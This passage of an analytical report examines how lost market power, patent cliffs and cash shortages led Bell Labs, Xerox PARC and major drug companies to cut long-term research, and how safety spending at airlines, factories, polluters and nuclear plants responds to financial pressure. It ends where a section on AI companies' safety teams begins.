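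Lost market power and downturns explain the cuts better together than separately. While AT&T had its monopoly, Bell Labs went through twelve recessions without lasting damage. After the monopoly ended, each of the next three recessions coincided with a loss from which the Labs never fully recovered. Losing market power removed the parent company's financial cushion, and the next slump, in the economy or just its industry, determined when the cut came. AI companies have nothing like a levy on telephone bills and face strong rivals, so their position is closer to Lucent's in 1999 than to AT&T's in 1975.

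A rival explanation is that large companies everywhere were cutting back on science in these decades. IBM, General Electric and Hewlett-Packard all did so. Some of what happened at Bell Labs would presumably have happened anyway, though nobody can say how much.

### What survived longest

Research at Bell Labs survived if it suited its parent company's business at the time. AT&T dropped research on the economics of regulation when it left regulated telephone service. Lucent gave up most research on silicon and optical components when it stopped making them. The areas still strong in 2008 were optics, networking, wireless communications, high-speed electronics, mathematics and computer science, all of which were obviously useful to a company that sold communications networks.

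How long a project might take to pay off seems to have mattered less. Bell Labs cut regulatory economics 24 years before it cut basic physics. The companies that ran short of cash in 2008 didn't single out basic research for cuts either.

Projects were also more likely to survive if they didn't depend on other groups. A physicist who needs an unusual crystal relies on a materials group to grow it and perhaps on a foundry to build it into a chip. Philip Platzman, the theorist who estimated the losses from the fibre sale, complained in 2001 that almost nobody was left down the hall to ask about fibre optics, and that he now had to make arrangements with another company to talk to the same experts. A mathematician with a computer loses much less when colleagues leave. One manager said in 2007 that the Labs were doing a lot less semiconductor physics and spending more time on algorithms.

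Small projects can survive well into a downturn. According to Physics Today, Lucent's researchers could still buy liquid helium to cool their experiments even in the years when the company was losing money. Helium for a few physicists costs little compared with a foundry, so stopping the purchases wouldn't have saved Lucent.

The Bell Labs name has lasted longer than most of the lab's physics research. Louis Brus, a chemist who had worked there, predicted in 2007 that the name would survive because it was "a valuable trade name", and Nokia still uses it.

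Xerox was best at commercialising research that was close to its copier business. It began selling the laser printer in 1977 and built a very large business on it, because a laser printer is in many ways a copier that takes its image from a computer. The personal computer and Ethernet did not fit Xerox's existing business in this way, and other companies made most of the money from them. PARC lasted another 21 years after 2002, partly because outside clients paid for some of its work. Such funding tends to favour projects that a client can use soon.

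### Where the people and ideas went

Many of the physicists moved to universities. Tyson went to the University of California, Davis, and Federico Capasso, who had led physical research at Bell Labs, went to Harvard. Others joined Hewlett-Packard or ran national laboratories. They took their skills with them, but the combination of skills at Bell Labs was hard to reproduce. Bob Dynes, who spent 23 years at Bell Labs and later led the University of California, San Diego, said in 2001 that universities should take over this kind of research but weren't organised to do it.

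Bellcore is a discouraging example of an attempt to keep a group together. The seven regional telephone companies that owned it had been required to fund Bell Labs' research for decades through the levy, and in 1984 Bellcore planned to spend about 10% of its budget on research without a short-term goal. But the owners began to compete with one another and lost interest in a laboratory whose results their rivals would share. The Scientist's *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* reports that they decided to sell it and that many of its better senior researchers were leaving. The buyer, the defence contractor SAIC, made the laboratory look for other customers, and its research changed radically.

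The break-up looks much better for American innovation as a whole. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in closely related technologies where it had not. Patenting in the two groups followed very similar trends until AT&T agreed to the break-up in 1982, then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed about 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than would be expected from the comparison group (the likely range is 7% to 31%). Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase, which was about 1,065 patents a year.

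To estimate what the Bell companies would have done without a break-up, Watzinger and Schnitzer built an imaginary Bell from other firms whose patenting had followed a similar course before 1982, weighted 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. The real Bell companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the imaginary one, or 24% fewer. But they filed about 16 more influential patents, defined as the most-cited tenth in their field and year. Four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards later went to work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990.

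Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that inventors tried a wider range of approaches after the break-up, and that R&D at other telecommunications companies rose from about 4% of sales to about 6%. The break-up of Standard Oil in 1911 had a similar effect on patents in oil technology. A monopoly can suppress ideas as well as fund them. A Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine in 1934, and AT&T kept it secret because managers feared people would make fewer calls if someone might record them.

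This is strong evidence that the country didn't lose out on telecommunications inventions when Bell lost its monopoly, but much weaker evidence about long-horizon research. The data end in 1990, when Bell Labs still had most of its researchers and AT&T was spending more on R&D than before, so the study measures the effect of competition, not of the laboratory's later decline. Basic research usually takes 10 to 20 years to become useful, according to the Columbia workshop, so many of the patents filed in the 1980s probably drew on science from the monopoly years. The break-up also freed AT&T from a duty to license its patents to anyone who asked. This gave it more reason to patent its best discoveries, which may account for some of the influential patents.

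Xerox's research benefited other companies to an unusual degree, at Xerox's expense. Chesbrough (2002), in *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities*, counted 35 technology companies that came out of Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998. He found that Xerox deliberately tried to manage these companies, contrary to the popular account that it didn't understand what it had and simply let it go. Xerox left the early companies alone, then dealt with them case by case, and later set up its own venture capital operation. It kept only those that suited its strategy. Some of the others found outside investors and prospered, so the technology reached customers even though Xerox missed out on much of the value of its research.

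Leaving may even help an inventor's work. Cirillo, Valentini and Brusoni (2011) compared inventors who joined Xerox's spin-offs with similar inventors who stayed. Those who left later explored more new areas, and the effect was larger for people who had been at Xerox a long time. But more adventurous inventors may also be more likely to choose to join a spin-off.

Spin-offs rescue only some kinds of research. Ethernet and page-printing software were close to being products when their inventors left, and investors could see who would buy them. No start-up took over Bell Labs' basic physics, and the participants in the Columbia workshop doubted that venture capitalists would ever fund work with a distant and uncertain return.

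### The limits of famous cases

People study Bell Labs and Xerox PARC because they invented the transistor and the graphical personal computer, respectively. No one writes the history of a laboratory that closed in the recession of 1974 after ten undistinguished years, and there could be many such laboratories. Recessions might close ordinary laboratories but do little harm to famous ones, whose prestige and powerful allies protect them.

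The case for market power has a related weakness. Both laboratories belonged to near-monopolies, which largely explains how they had the money to become famous, and both monopolies ended. If such a laboratory later shrank, its parent's loss of market power will appear to be the cause. A fair test would compare these laboratories, through the same recessions, with similar ones whose parents kept their monopolies or never had one. Watzinger and Schnitzer's imaginary Bell comes closest, but it covers only patents and stops before the deepest cuts.

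First-hand accounts partly reflect the interests of the people giving them. Former researchers tend to describe a lost golden age, while serving managers talk about renewed focus. Physics Today reported in 2001 that Bell Labs staff who spoke with a press officer in the room were more cheerful than those who spoke alone. Headcounts are more reliable, but "researcher", "basic research" and "Bell Labs" mean different things in different sources, and some apparent cuts reflect people who kept the same job under a new company name.

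More cases would be hard to find. OTA cites a National Science Foundation survey of 110 American companies that did information technology R&D in 1981, and only seven of them did any basic research.

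## Research cuts in the drug industry

Pfizer, GSK and AstraZeneca all cut research between 2010 and 2012 while they were making large profits. Each had lost, or was about to lose, patents on best-selling drugs. Their cuts show what companies give up when they still have money but expect to earn less.

Research cuts in the drug industry are also easier to study than cuts at most laboratories. Every new drug goes through the same official stages, and reporting rules prevent companies from testing one in secret, so outsiders can often see which projects a company keeps and which it drops.

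### From discovery to approval

In the discovery stage, chemists and biologists look for a molecule that acts on a disease, then test it in cells and animals. Three rounds of trials in people follow, and then a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the company may sell the drug. The success rates below come from the trade group BIO and cover 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Main question | Share of drugs that pass |
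|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose is safe? | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large trial? | 58% |
| Review | Will the regulator approve it? | 91% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a drug entering phase 1 about an 8% chance of reaching the market. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, put the average time from discovery to approval at about ten years. They also cite a Tufts University estimate that each approved drug costs $2.6 billion to develop.

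Most of that money goes on later trials, so a company that ends a discovery programme saves fairly little that year, though it avoids some expensive trials later. Clinical trials generally count as development in official statistics, so a drug company's development can take longer than another industry's research.

### The patent cliff

A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies file as soon as they have a promising molecule. If testing then takes ten years, the company has about ten years to sell the drug without competition. After that, other manufacturers can sell generic copies at much lower prices. Pfizer's sales of Lipitor, a cholesterol pill, fell from $9.6 billion in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2012. People in the industry call this drop the patent cliff.

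Like AT&T's loss of its monopoly, a patent cliff is permanent and can come in the middle of a boom. But managers know the date years ahead, which gives them time to look for a replacement and a reason to spend more on research. However, a company facing a cliff has often spent the previous ten years looking for that replacement without success, and its managers may doubt that another ten would go better.

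### Pfizer's cut in 2011

On 1 February 2011, Pfizer cut its planned R&D spending for 2012 by about 18%, from $8.0–8.5 billion to $6.5–7.0 billion. The same day, it reported a profit of $8.3 billion for 2010 and announced plans to buy back about $5 billion of its own shares. City A.M.'s *Slump for UK home of Viagra as Pfizer shuts plant in Kent* linked the research cut to the coming loss of Lipitor's patent.

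Pfizer kept its 2012 target for adjusted earnings at $2.25 to $2.35 a share. It had about 8 billion shares and expected to pay 29% tax, so spending $1.5 billion less on R&D would add about 13 cents a share. That is more than the 10-cent width of the target range, so without the cut Pfizer would probably have missed the target. Ian Read, the chief executive, said that the buyback and the research cut would together give "a greater degree of certainty" of reaching it. Pfizer disclosed in a press release the kind of trade that executives had admitted to privately in the surveys described earlier.

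Read also told investors, in a call reported in Pfizer (2011), that the company's ability to innovate was the most fundamental thing it had to fix, and that it would stop funding areas with high risk or low productivity. A spokesman told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Pfizer to exit UK R&D site and outsource more to cut costs*, 2011) that the changes were also part of the reorganisation after Pfizer's 2009 takeover of Wyeth, another drug company. But Pfizer counted the R&D cut separately from the $4 billion to $5 billion it expected to save from that merger.

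Pfizer's forecasts for selling and administrative costs fell by about 9% between 2011 and 2012, half as much as its forecasts for R&D.

The largest loss was the laboratory at Sandwich in Kent, where Pfizer had discovered Viagra. About 2,400 people worked there, 900 of them contract workers (Eurofound, 2011). Pfizer soon decided to keep 350 people at Sandwich to support drugs in the middle and late stages of testing, and by November it planned to keep 650 in all, according to CPHI Online's *Pfizer to Keep on 650 Jobs at UK R&D Facility* (2011). Scientific American's *Pfizer slashes R&D* reported that the R&D headquarters in Groton, Connecticut, would lose roughly 1,100 jobs.

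The savings continued into the final quarter of 2012, when Pfizer spent $2.0 billion on R&D, 14% less than a year earlier (Pfizer (2013)), mainly because it had ended work on whole diseases and programmes.

### The retreat from neuroscience

GSK announced in February 2010 that it would save £500 million a year by 2012, half of it from R&D, and would stop looking for new drugs for depression and pain. Its profits had risen 12% the year before, according to SCI's *Big pharma cuts its R&D budgets*. But The Independent's *GSK scales back workforce in neuroscience research* reported that generic competition had cost the company $4.5 billion over three years.

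A month later AstraZeneca stopped its research on schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety. It had already announced 8,000 job cuts, including a net loss of about 1,800 in R&D, according to Chemistry World's *Big cuts hit big pharma R&D*. Pharmafile's *The brain drain* (2012) reported that the company announced another 7,300 cuts in February 2012, 2,200 of them in R&D, and reduced its in-house neuroscience research team to 40 or 50 people. R&D staff made up about 19% of AstraZeneca's workforce in 2009 but accounted for about 22% of the first round of cuts and 30% of the second.

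| Announcement | What the company dropped | What it kept or expanded |
|---|---|---|
| GSK, February 2010 | Depression, pain | Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, multiple sclerosis |
| AstraZeneca, March 2010 | Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression, anxiety | Drugs already in its pipeline |
| Pfizer, February 2011 | Allergy and respiratory disease, urology, internal medicine, tissue repair | Neuroscience, cancer, inflammation, vaccines |
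| AstraZeneca, February 2012 | Most in-house neuroscience | A team of 40 or 50 |

As in 2008, the work closest to a sale was the safest. AstraZeneca ended early discovery work at its laboratory in Wilmington, Delaware, but kept testing the drugs it already had, according to Reuters' *AstraZeneca drops psychiatric, other drug research* (2010). Pfizer followed the same rule when it saved some jobs at Sandwich.

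The length of the trials mattered much less. An antidepressant trial often lasts only six or eight weeks, while a trial of an Alzheimer's drug can take 18 months, yet GSK dropped depression research and moved towards Alzheimer's. GSK also had plenty of customers for its antidepressants, which still brought in over £2 billion a year, according to The Pharma Letter's *GlaxoSmithKline to refocus some research and seek efficiencies* (2010).

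Andrew Witty, GSK's chief executive, described drugs for depression, anxiety and pain as among the riskiest and most expensive to develop. Cheap generic antidepressants make it hard to charge much for a new one unless it is clearly better. Trials in these fields also depend heavily on patients' own reports of how they feel, and patients who take a placebo often improve too, so a company can spend years on a drug without learning whether it works. Long-horizon safety research has a similar weakness if nobody can tell whether it is making progress.

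Companies also moved work outside. Pfizer planned to keep choosing disease targets and designing molecules itself, while paying contractors to carry out toxicology studies, which it couldn't drop because regulators require them. It also set up partnerships with seven New York research hospitals. But a company could still end outside work if it lost interest in the subject. Pharmafile's *GSK ends neuroscience research alliance* (2011) reported that GSK ended a neuroscience alliance with Targacept, a small American company, in March 2011 after putting $45 million into it.

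All three companies abandoned whole fields or closed whole sites instead of trimming every project. Witty told Chemistry World that a third of GSK's R&D costs came from fixed infrastructure. A company can't save much on a half-empty building, so a group with its own site and equipment may be more exposed to cuts than the same number of researchers spread across the company.

### Biotech after 2021

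Most small biotechnology companies have no drug on the market. They depend on money from investors, as many AI developers do, so their downturn comes when investors lose interest. XBI, a fund that holds American biotech shares, lost more than 60% of its value between February 2021 and May 2022. Around 100 biotech companies listed their shares in the United States in 2021, but only about 20 did in 2022.

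Many biotech companies laid off staff and stopped early-stage projects to save money for the drug closest to approval. Biotech share prices recovered strongly in the second half of 2025 but ended the year below their 2021 peak.

### What drug companies do with a windfall

It is hard to tell from these cases whether companies dropped projects because money was short or because the science looked bad. Krieger and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a sudden financial gain unrelated to the quality of companies' research. In 2003 Congress voted to extend Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to prescription drugs taken at home. Companies that sold drugs to older people could expect higher profits from 2006, particularly if their patents had years left to run.

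Those companies also had a new reason to develop more drugs for older people, and its effect could be mistaken for the effect of having more money. Krieger and colleagues therefore compared companies that depended equally on older customers and had equally long patents overall, but differed in which of their drugs had the long patents.

In their example, two companies sell the same two kinds of drug. Older people account for 75% of sales of the first drug and 50% of sales of the second. Company A has a long patent on the first drug, and company B has one on the second. A's exposure to the windfall is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.6, and B's is 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.4. A gains more, although the two companies look the same on average.

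The researchers measured novelty by comparing the chemical structure of each new molecule with those of all earlier drug candidates. Mevacor and Zocor, two cholesterol drugs, share 82% of their structure, so the later one wouldn't count as novel. Novel drugs are riskier but seem to be a better bet. A drug that was one standard deviation more novel was 24% less likely to win approval, yet investors valued its patents about 10% more highly.

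Companies with one standard deviation more exposure to the windfall started developing about 11% more drugs. The increase came from novel molecules, mostly in early stages, and Krieger and colleagues found no increase in close copies of existing drugs. The companies also developed more drugs for children, which Medicare's new benefit did not make more profitable.

The response began in 2004, two years before the benefit started. Of the drugs that entered development that year, 86% relied on at least one patent application from before the law. So the companies seem to have already had novel molecules, and to have held off developing them because a failure might leave them short of cash and forced to raise money on bad terms. In line with this, companies with little cash responded strongly, while those with plenty showed no clear response.

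This is good evidence that money affects how adventurous drug research is, but the 270 companies all had at least one approved drug, and a loss may not have the opposite effect of a gain. A novel molecule also doesn't necessarily take longer to develop than a familiar one.

Fear of running out of cash also doesn't explain Pfizer's decision very well, since the company could afford to buy back $5 billion of shares. Its earnings target and its disappointment with past research are more likely reasons.

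A better market doesn't always favour early research, either. Mezzanotti and Simcoe cite a 2024 study by Gu, which found that after a favourable change in China's drug market, companies put more into clinical trials, in some cases at the expense of research. This result may differ from the Medicare comparison's because a better market rewards companies for getting a drug on sale quickly, whereas the Medicare comparison was designed to isolate the effect of extra money.

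### Cancer drugs that need long trials

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) looked directly at how long companies have to wait. A cancer trial usually has to show that patients live longer, so it takes more time when patients would have lived for years anyway. In one pair of prostate cancer trials, a company paid for the trial for advanced disease, which took 3 years, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the trial for early disease, which took 18.

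Between 1973 and 2011, nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 6,000 enrolled patients whose cancer was confined to one place, and about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across types and stages of cancer, those with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials.

Early cancers might get fewer trials because they are harder to treat, or because patients with advanced cancer are more willing to try new drugs. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations with leukaemias and other blood cancers. Regulators often accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so companies don't have to wait for survival figures, and trials can be short even if patients live for a long time. The number of trials for these cancers didn't fall as survival rose. Blood cancers with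 poor survival had about as many trials as other cancers with poor survival, so blood cancers don't seem to attract more research for some unrelated reason.

Shorter trials are better for everyone, so this alone doesn't show that companies are too impatient. To test that, Budish and colleagues compared private trials with public ones. Both became rarer as survival rose, but the number of private trials fell more steeply. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than 20 years, and public bodies paid for essentially all of them. Six apparent exceptions were probably typing errors, and the sponsor was missing for about half of all trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost around 890,000 years of life because of these long waits.

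The researchers offer two explanations and can't say which matters more. Companies may undervalue distant profits, or the patent system may give them little to gain. If a company files for a patent at discovery and then needs 18 years of trials, it has at most two years of protected sales. Choosing another project is sensible in that case, and Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that the result "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong".

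The patent explanation has little bearing on AI safety research, which doesn't depend on years of protected sales. The result for blood cancers may be more useful, because companies were willing to work on diseases that progress slowly when they had an early measure of success that regulators trusted.

### Why drug companies looked safe in 2008

All this seems hard to reconcile with an imprecise estimate that life-science and chemical companies with debts to refinance barely cut research during the 2008 financial crisis. Krieger and colleagues found that drug companies use much less debt than similar companies in other industries, so the estimate may include few drug companies with large debts to refinance.

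The most plausible explanation is that a credit crisis is temporary, while the sales a company loses when its patents expire don't come back. Nobody has tested this by comparing the same companies under both pressures. A company with a loan due in 2008 might still have had a best-selling drug, and if it could find the money elsewhere, it would have been foolish to abandon the drugs it was developing for the next decade.

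A company can also cut research in one field without cutting its total research spending. If GSK had moved all its depression research money to Alzheimer's, its research budget wouldn't have changed, but its depression researchers would have lost their projects. An AI company could do the same with safety research while truthfully reporting that its total research spending hadn't fallen.

### Did the cuts make research more productive?

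Read told investors that productivity has a numerator and a denominator, and that Pfizer had started with the denominator by cutting high-risk, low-return spending. Read did not think these cuts would make the company less innovative.

The best evidence for this view comes from AstraZeneca. Before 2011, the company rewarded its scientists largely for the number of drugs they moved forward. It then concentrated on fewer projects and examined each more rigorously, including whether there was good evidence that the biological target caused the disease. Paul Morgan and colleagues at the company reported in 2018 that the share of its drug candidates that made it through phase 3 had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

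That is a very large improvement, and better decisions probably contributed to it. But the success rate can rise without producing more drugs. A company that takes 100 candidates forward at 4% gets four successes, and so does a company that takes 21 forward at 19%. The second company saves a lot of money, but patients get no more treatments. Leaving psychiatry, where trials often fail, would also tend to raise the average even if the remaining projects were no better.

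When a company leaves a field, the harm also falls largely on people outside the company. A report for the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, quoted in Scientific American's *Psychopharmacology in Crisis as Research Funds for New Psychiatric Drugs Diminish*, warned that research on treatments for brain disorders was "under threat" as companies withdrew.

Other investors sometimes take over what a company drops. Pfizer ended its neuroscience drug discovery in 2018, when the economy was healthy, and put several of its experimental drugs into a new company, Cerevel, with money from the investment firm Bain Capital. AbbVie agreed to buy Cerevel for $8.7 billion in 2023. In 2024, Cerevel's schizophrenia drug failed in two phase 2 trials, while its Parkinson's drug succeeded in phase 3. Even with hindsight, it is hard to say whether Pfizer was wrong to give up the drugs it transferred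 to Cerevel.

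## What happens to safety spending in other industries when money is short

Much of an AI safety team's work prevents harm without discovering anything new, so airline maintenance and factory safety may be a better guide to its prospects than physics research at Bell Labs. Studies of airlines, factories and polluters mostly find that safety gets worse when companies run short of money, though usually only modestly. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*) point out that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, so most researchers have to measure accidents instead.

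### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (roughly, profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident reduces profits in the year it happens, which could make it look as if low profits had caused the accident.

An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual level, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This is evidence against the idea that some airlines are both more profitable and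 safer simply because they have better managers.

The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. At the largest airlines, profits made no clear difference. Rose suggests that large airlines may raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may inspect them more closely. The data can't separate these explanations, and the gap between large and small airlines is itself uncertain.

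A manager would struggle to notice a 7.4% rise in the accident rate. An airline with 50,000 departures a year would go from one accident every 6.3 years to one every 5.8 years, and many of those accidents would kill nobody. The airline could cut spending on training or maintenance for years before it saw any reason to stop in its own accident record.

Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a different pattern. According to Brigham Young University, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, and accidents were more likely when an airline was close to its profit goal. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's result for airlines in serious trouble, but it makes sense if managers cut corners mainly when a small saving would let them reach a target.

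### Factories and other workplaces

Cohn and Wardlaw followed nearly 8,000 American workplaces that appeared more than once in official injury surveys between 2002 and 2009. When the parent company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), injuries went up by 5.6% the next year. A plant with 1,000 workers and an average injury rate would have about 43 injuries a year instead of 41.

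Heavy debt may be a symptom of bad management, which could cause injuries by itself. So Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three sources of change in companies' cash. Two of them, the 2004 tax break on foreign profits and debts that happened to fall due in the 2008 crisis, also feature in the research on innovation. The third was swings in the oil price, which changed how much oil companies could spend on their other businesses. In each case, injuries fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less, by 8% to 12% for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

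The 2008 comparison is weak because injury rates in the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the crisis. The oil comparison relies on only 19 companies. But the three events affected largely different companies, so the comparisons are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

Cohn and Wardlaw think safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure, which is equally true of research. They also mention an older study by Filer and Golbe (2003), which found that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. That study was small, which may explain the result. Companies short of money may also save on things that an inspector wouldn't record as a violation.

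Profit targets seem to have a similar effect. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used government injury records to compare companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The first group's injury rate was about 12% higher, according to Caskey and Ozel's summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). The extra injuries were associated with cuts to discretionary spending and with heavier workloads. Some of these companies may simply have been busy, so profit targets may not explain the whole difference.

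*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become less safe after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors push it to cut costs.

Injuries can fall even when a company takes on more debt. Private equity firms usually load a company with debt when they buy it, yet Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates fell by 11% to 15% after buyouts of listed companies between 1997 and 2007. Executives told them that the new owners collected more information and monitored the business more closely. Injury rates fell less when the buyout involved more debt, so the debt probably did some harm that better management outweighed. They fell more at companies that had previously had many shareholders who traded often, so it may have helped that managers no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts.

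### When customers disappear but money doesn't

A fall in demand can make work safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines over three decades, using world prices for 16 metals. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, its injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and its violations of health and safety rules by 0.13%. When prices are high, a mine loses more revenue for every hour it spends on training or repairs.

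But when the price rose only for a different metal, produced by another of the owner's mines, injuries at the first mine fell. The owner had more money to share between its mines, and the first mine had no new reason to hurry. Demand and money therefore affect safety in opposite ways, much as they do research.

On these figures, a 20% fall in the price of the metal a mine produces would reduce its injuries by about 3%, even though the mine would have less money. An AI company that loses customers might likewise feel less pressure to rush its next model. That pressure would remain if investors withdrew their money while customers still wanted new models and rivals still competed to supply them.

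### Pollution

Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied the toxic chemicals that US companies released between 1990 and 2014. They found that releases fell by 8% to 18%, and by about 14% on average, when one of three things made it easier for companies to find money: the 2004 tax break, increases in the value of property they could borrow against, or flows into mutual funds that temporarily pushed up their share prices. Goetz (2018), in *Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility*, found a similar fall when a change in US monetary policy eased companies' finances.

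Xu and Kim also provide one of the few direct estimates of cuts to protective spending. Companies that were short of money spent 14% less on controlling pollution, which saved the average company about $7 million a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that each dollar of such spending is worth $60 to the public, which would put the yearly harm at $428 million per company. This figure is very rough, since the benefit per dollar must vary a great deal between factories. Still, the company keeps all of the savings and bears little of the harm.

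Companies that were short of money shifted their pollution control spending towards areas where the air fails national standards, and did less where the rules were looser. The EPA monitors factories more strictly in areas that fail the standards, and polluting there can bring large penalties. Small polluters, which the EPA watches less closely, also reacted much more strongly to a shortage of money than large ones did.

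### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Until the late 1990s, American utilities ran the country's nuclear plants under regulated prices that covered their costs. Over the next few years they sold about half the reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared nuclear reactors that changed hands with the ones that utilities kept, and found that safety had, if anything, improved. The reactors that changed hands had fewer unplanned power changes (a sign of a malfunction), fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. These reactors also produced considerably more electricity.

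Hausman explains this by the cost of a shutdown. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of profit each day it is idle. Malfunctions interrupt production, and the regulator can close a plant it considers unsafe. Under the old system, a utility could recover much of its costs through its prices, so it lost less from a shutdown.

The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they saw as problems with the earlier data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). But the dispute is about whether safety improved, and a finding of no effect would still contradict the critics.

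A bigger limitation is that the new owners weren't short of money, since their plants were making very large operating profits. The case is good evidence that the profit motive needn't harm safety, but we can't learn much from it about the effects of a cash shortage. Hausman warns that the owner of a plant close to shutting down for good might skip repairs, because there would be few future profits to protect.

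### Drug-safety monitoring

Drug companies have to monitor side effects however little money they have. In the United States, a company that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect of a drug it sells must report it to the FDA within 15 days. The European Union has similar deadlines, and requires the company to appoint a qualified person responsible for the monitoring. These duties continue after the drug's patent expires and most of the profit has gone. Pfizer still had to report side effects when it closed most of its laboratory at Sandwich in 2011.

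A legal duty to do safety work protects the work more than the team doing it. A company can hand the work to a cheaper contractor, as Pfizer did with toxicology studies, or meet every deadline while making little effort to find patterns in the reports. Duties without a firm deadline are also easier to put off. Before Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2007, companies often won approval for a drug by promising further studies, and many of those studies were slow to start. AI safety laws could similarly require a minimum of pre-launch testing, with the same weaknesses. Figures on drug-safety budgets in downturns are hard to find, so it isn't clear how well the rules protect spending.

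### Where protective work holds up

Part of the model that Charles and colleagues use for mines helps to explain why these cases differ. A company that wants to maximise its profit buys safety equipment up to the point where

κ × (accidents that one more piece of equipment prevents each year) = R

Here κ is what an accident costs the company, and R is the yearly cost of paying for the equipment, which rises when money is short. Fines, lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and lost sales raise κ, but harm to other people counts only if the company has to pay for it.

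Suppose a machine guard prevents one injury every five years. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, with many caveats, that an injury costs the employer about $99,000, so the guard is worth about $20,000 a year. The company will buy it if it costs $15,000 a year, but not if tight credit raises the cost to $25,000. If the government also fined the company $50,000 per injury, the guard would be worth about $30,000 a year and the company would buy it even at $25,000.

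If this reasoning is right, protective work should survive a shortage of money when failures are visible, happen soon after the neglect and cost the company a lot. It should erode when the harm comes late or falls on others. The four industries roughly fit this pattern.

| Protective work | How neglect comes to light | Who bears most of the harm | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear maintenance | Often quickly, through shutdowns | The owner, unless there is a disaster | No sign of decline after sale |
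| Airline safety | Through rare accidents | Passengers, crew and the airline | More accidents at less profitable small airlines |
| Workplace safety | Through injuries, often within two years | Workers, and partly the employer | More injuries when money is short |
| Pollution control | Slowly, through illness | The public | More toxic releases when money is short |

Comparing four industries that differ in so many ways can't prove much, particularly when the nuclear owners had plenty of money. Comparisons within a single study are more convincing, and they suggest that oversight and the cost of lapses to the company matter. Companies short of money protected pollution control where penalties were high. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between profit forecasts and injuries in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance premiums more, and at companies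 with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record.

Outside scrutiny may improve safety even without a penalty. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more financial analysts have fewer injuries, especially where few workers belong to a union. But managers can also be tempted to cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts, so the analysts' overall effect probably depends on whether they ask about safety.

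There is much less evidence that safety spending is more vulnerable when the harm from neglect takes longer to appear. None of these studies compares similar kinds of neglect that differ only in that delay, so the claim relies mostly on theory and on comparisons between industries.

Liability also works badly for the largest accidents, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Hausman argues that nuclear plants need a strict regulator for this reason, since their owners have limited liability for a catastrophe. A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose. American courts ruled in the 1980s that bankrupt companies could sometimes escape the duty to clean up polluted land, as they could other debts.

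Very rare disasters don't show up in these studies, and everyday injuries can be a poor guide to them. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw report that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs even though BP was earning large profits. In 2007 a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe from this kind of accident.

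## How AI companies have treated their safety and long-term research teams

Since 2020, technology companies have closed, split up or shrunk at least ten groups that worked on AI safety, AI ethics or long-term AI research. Only two of those companies, Uber and Twitter, were in serious financial trouble at the time. Most of the others were very profitable or had recently raised billions of dollars, so they must have had other reasons.

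### Uber closes its AI laboratory

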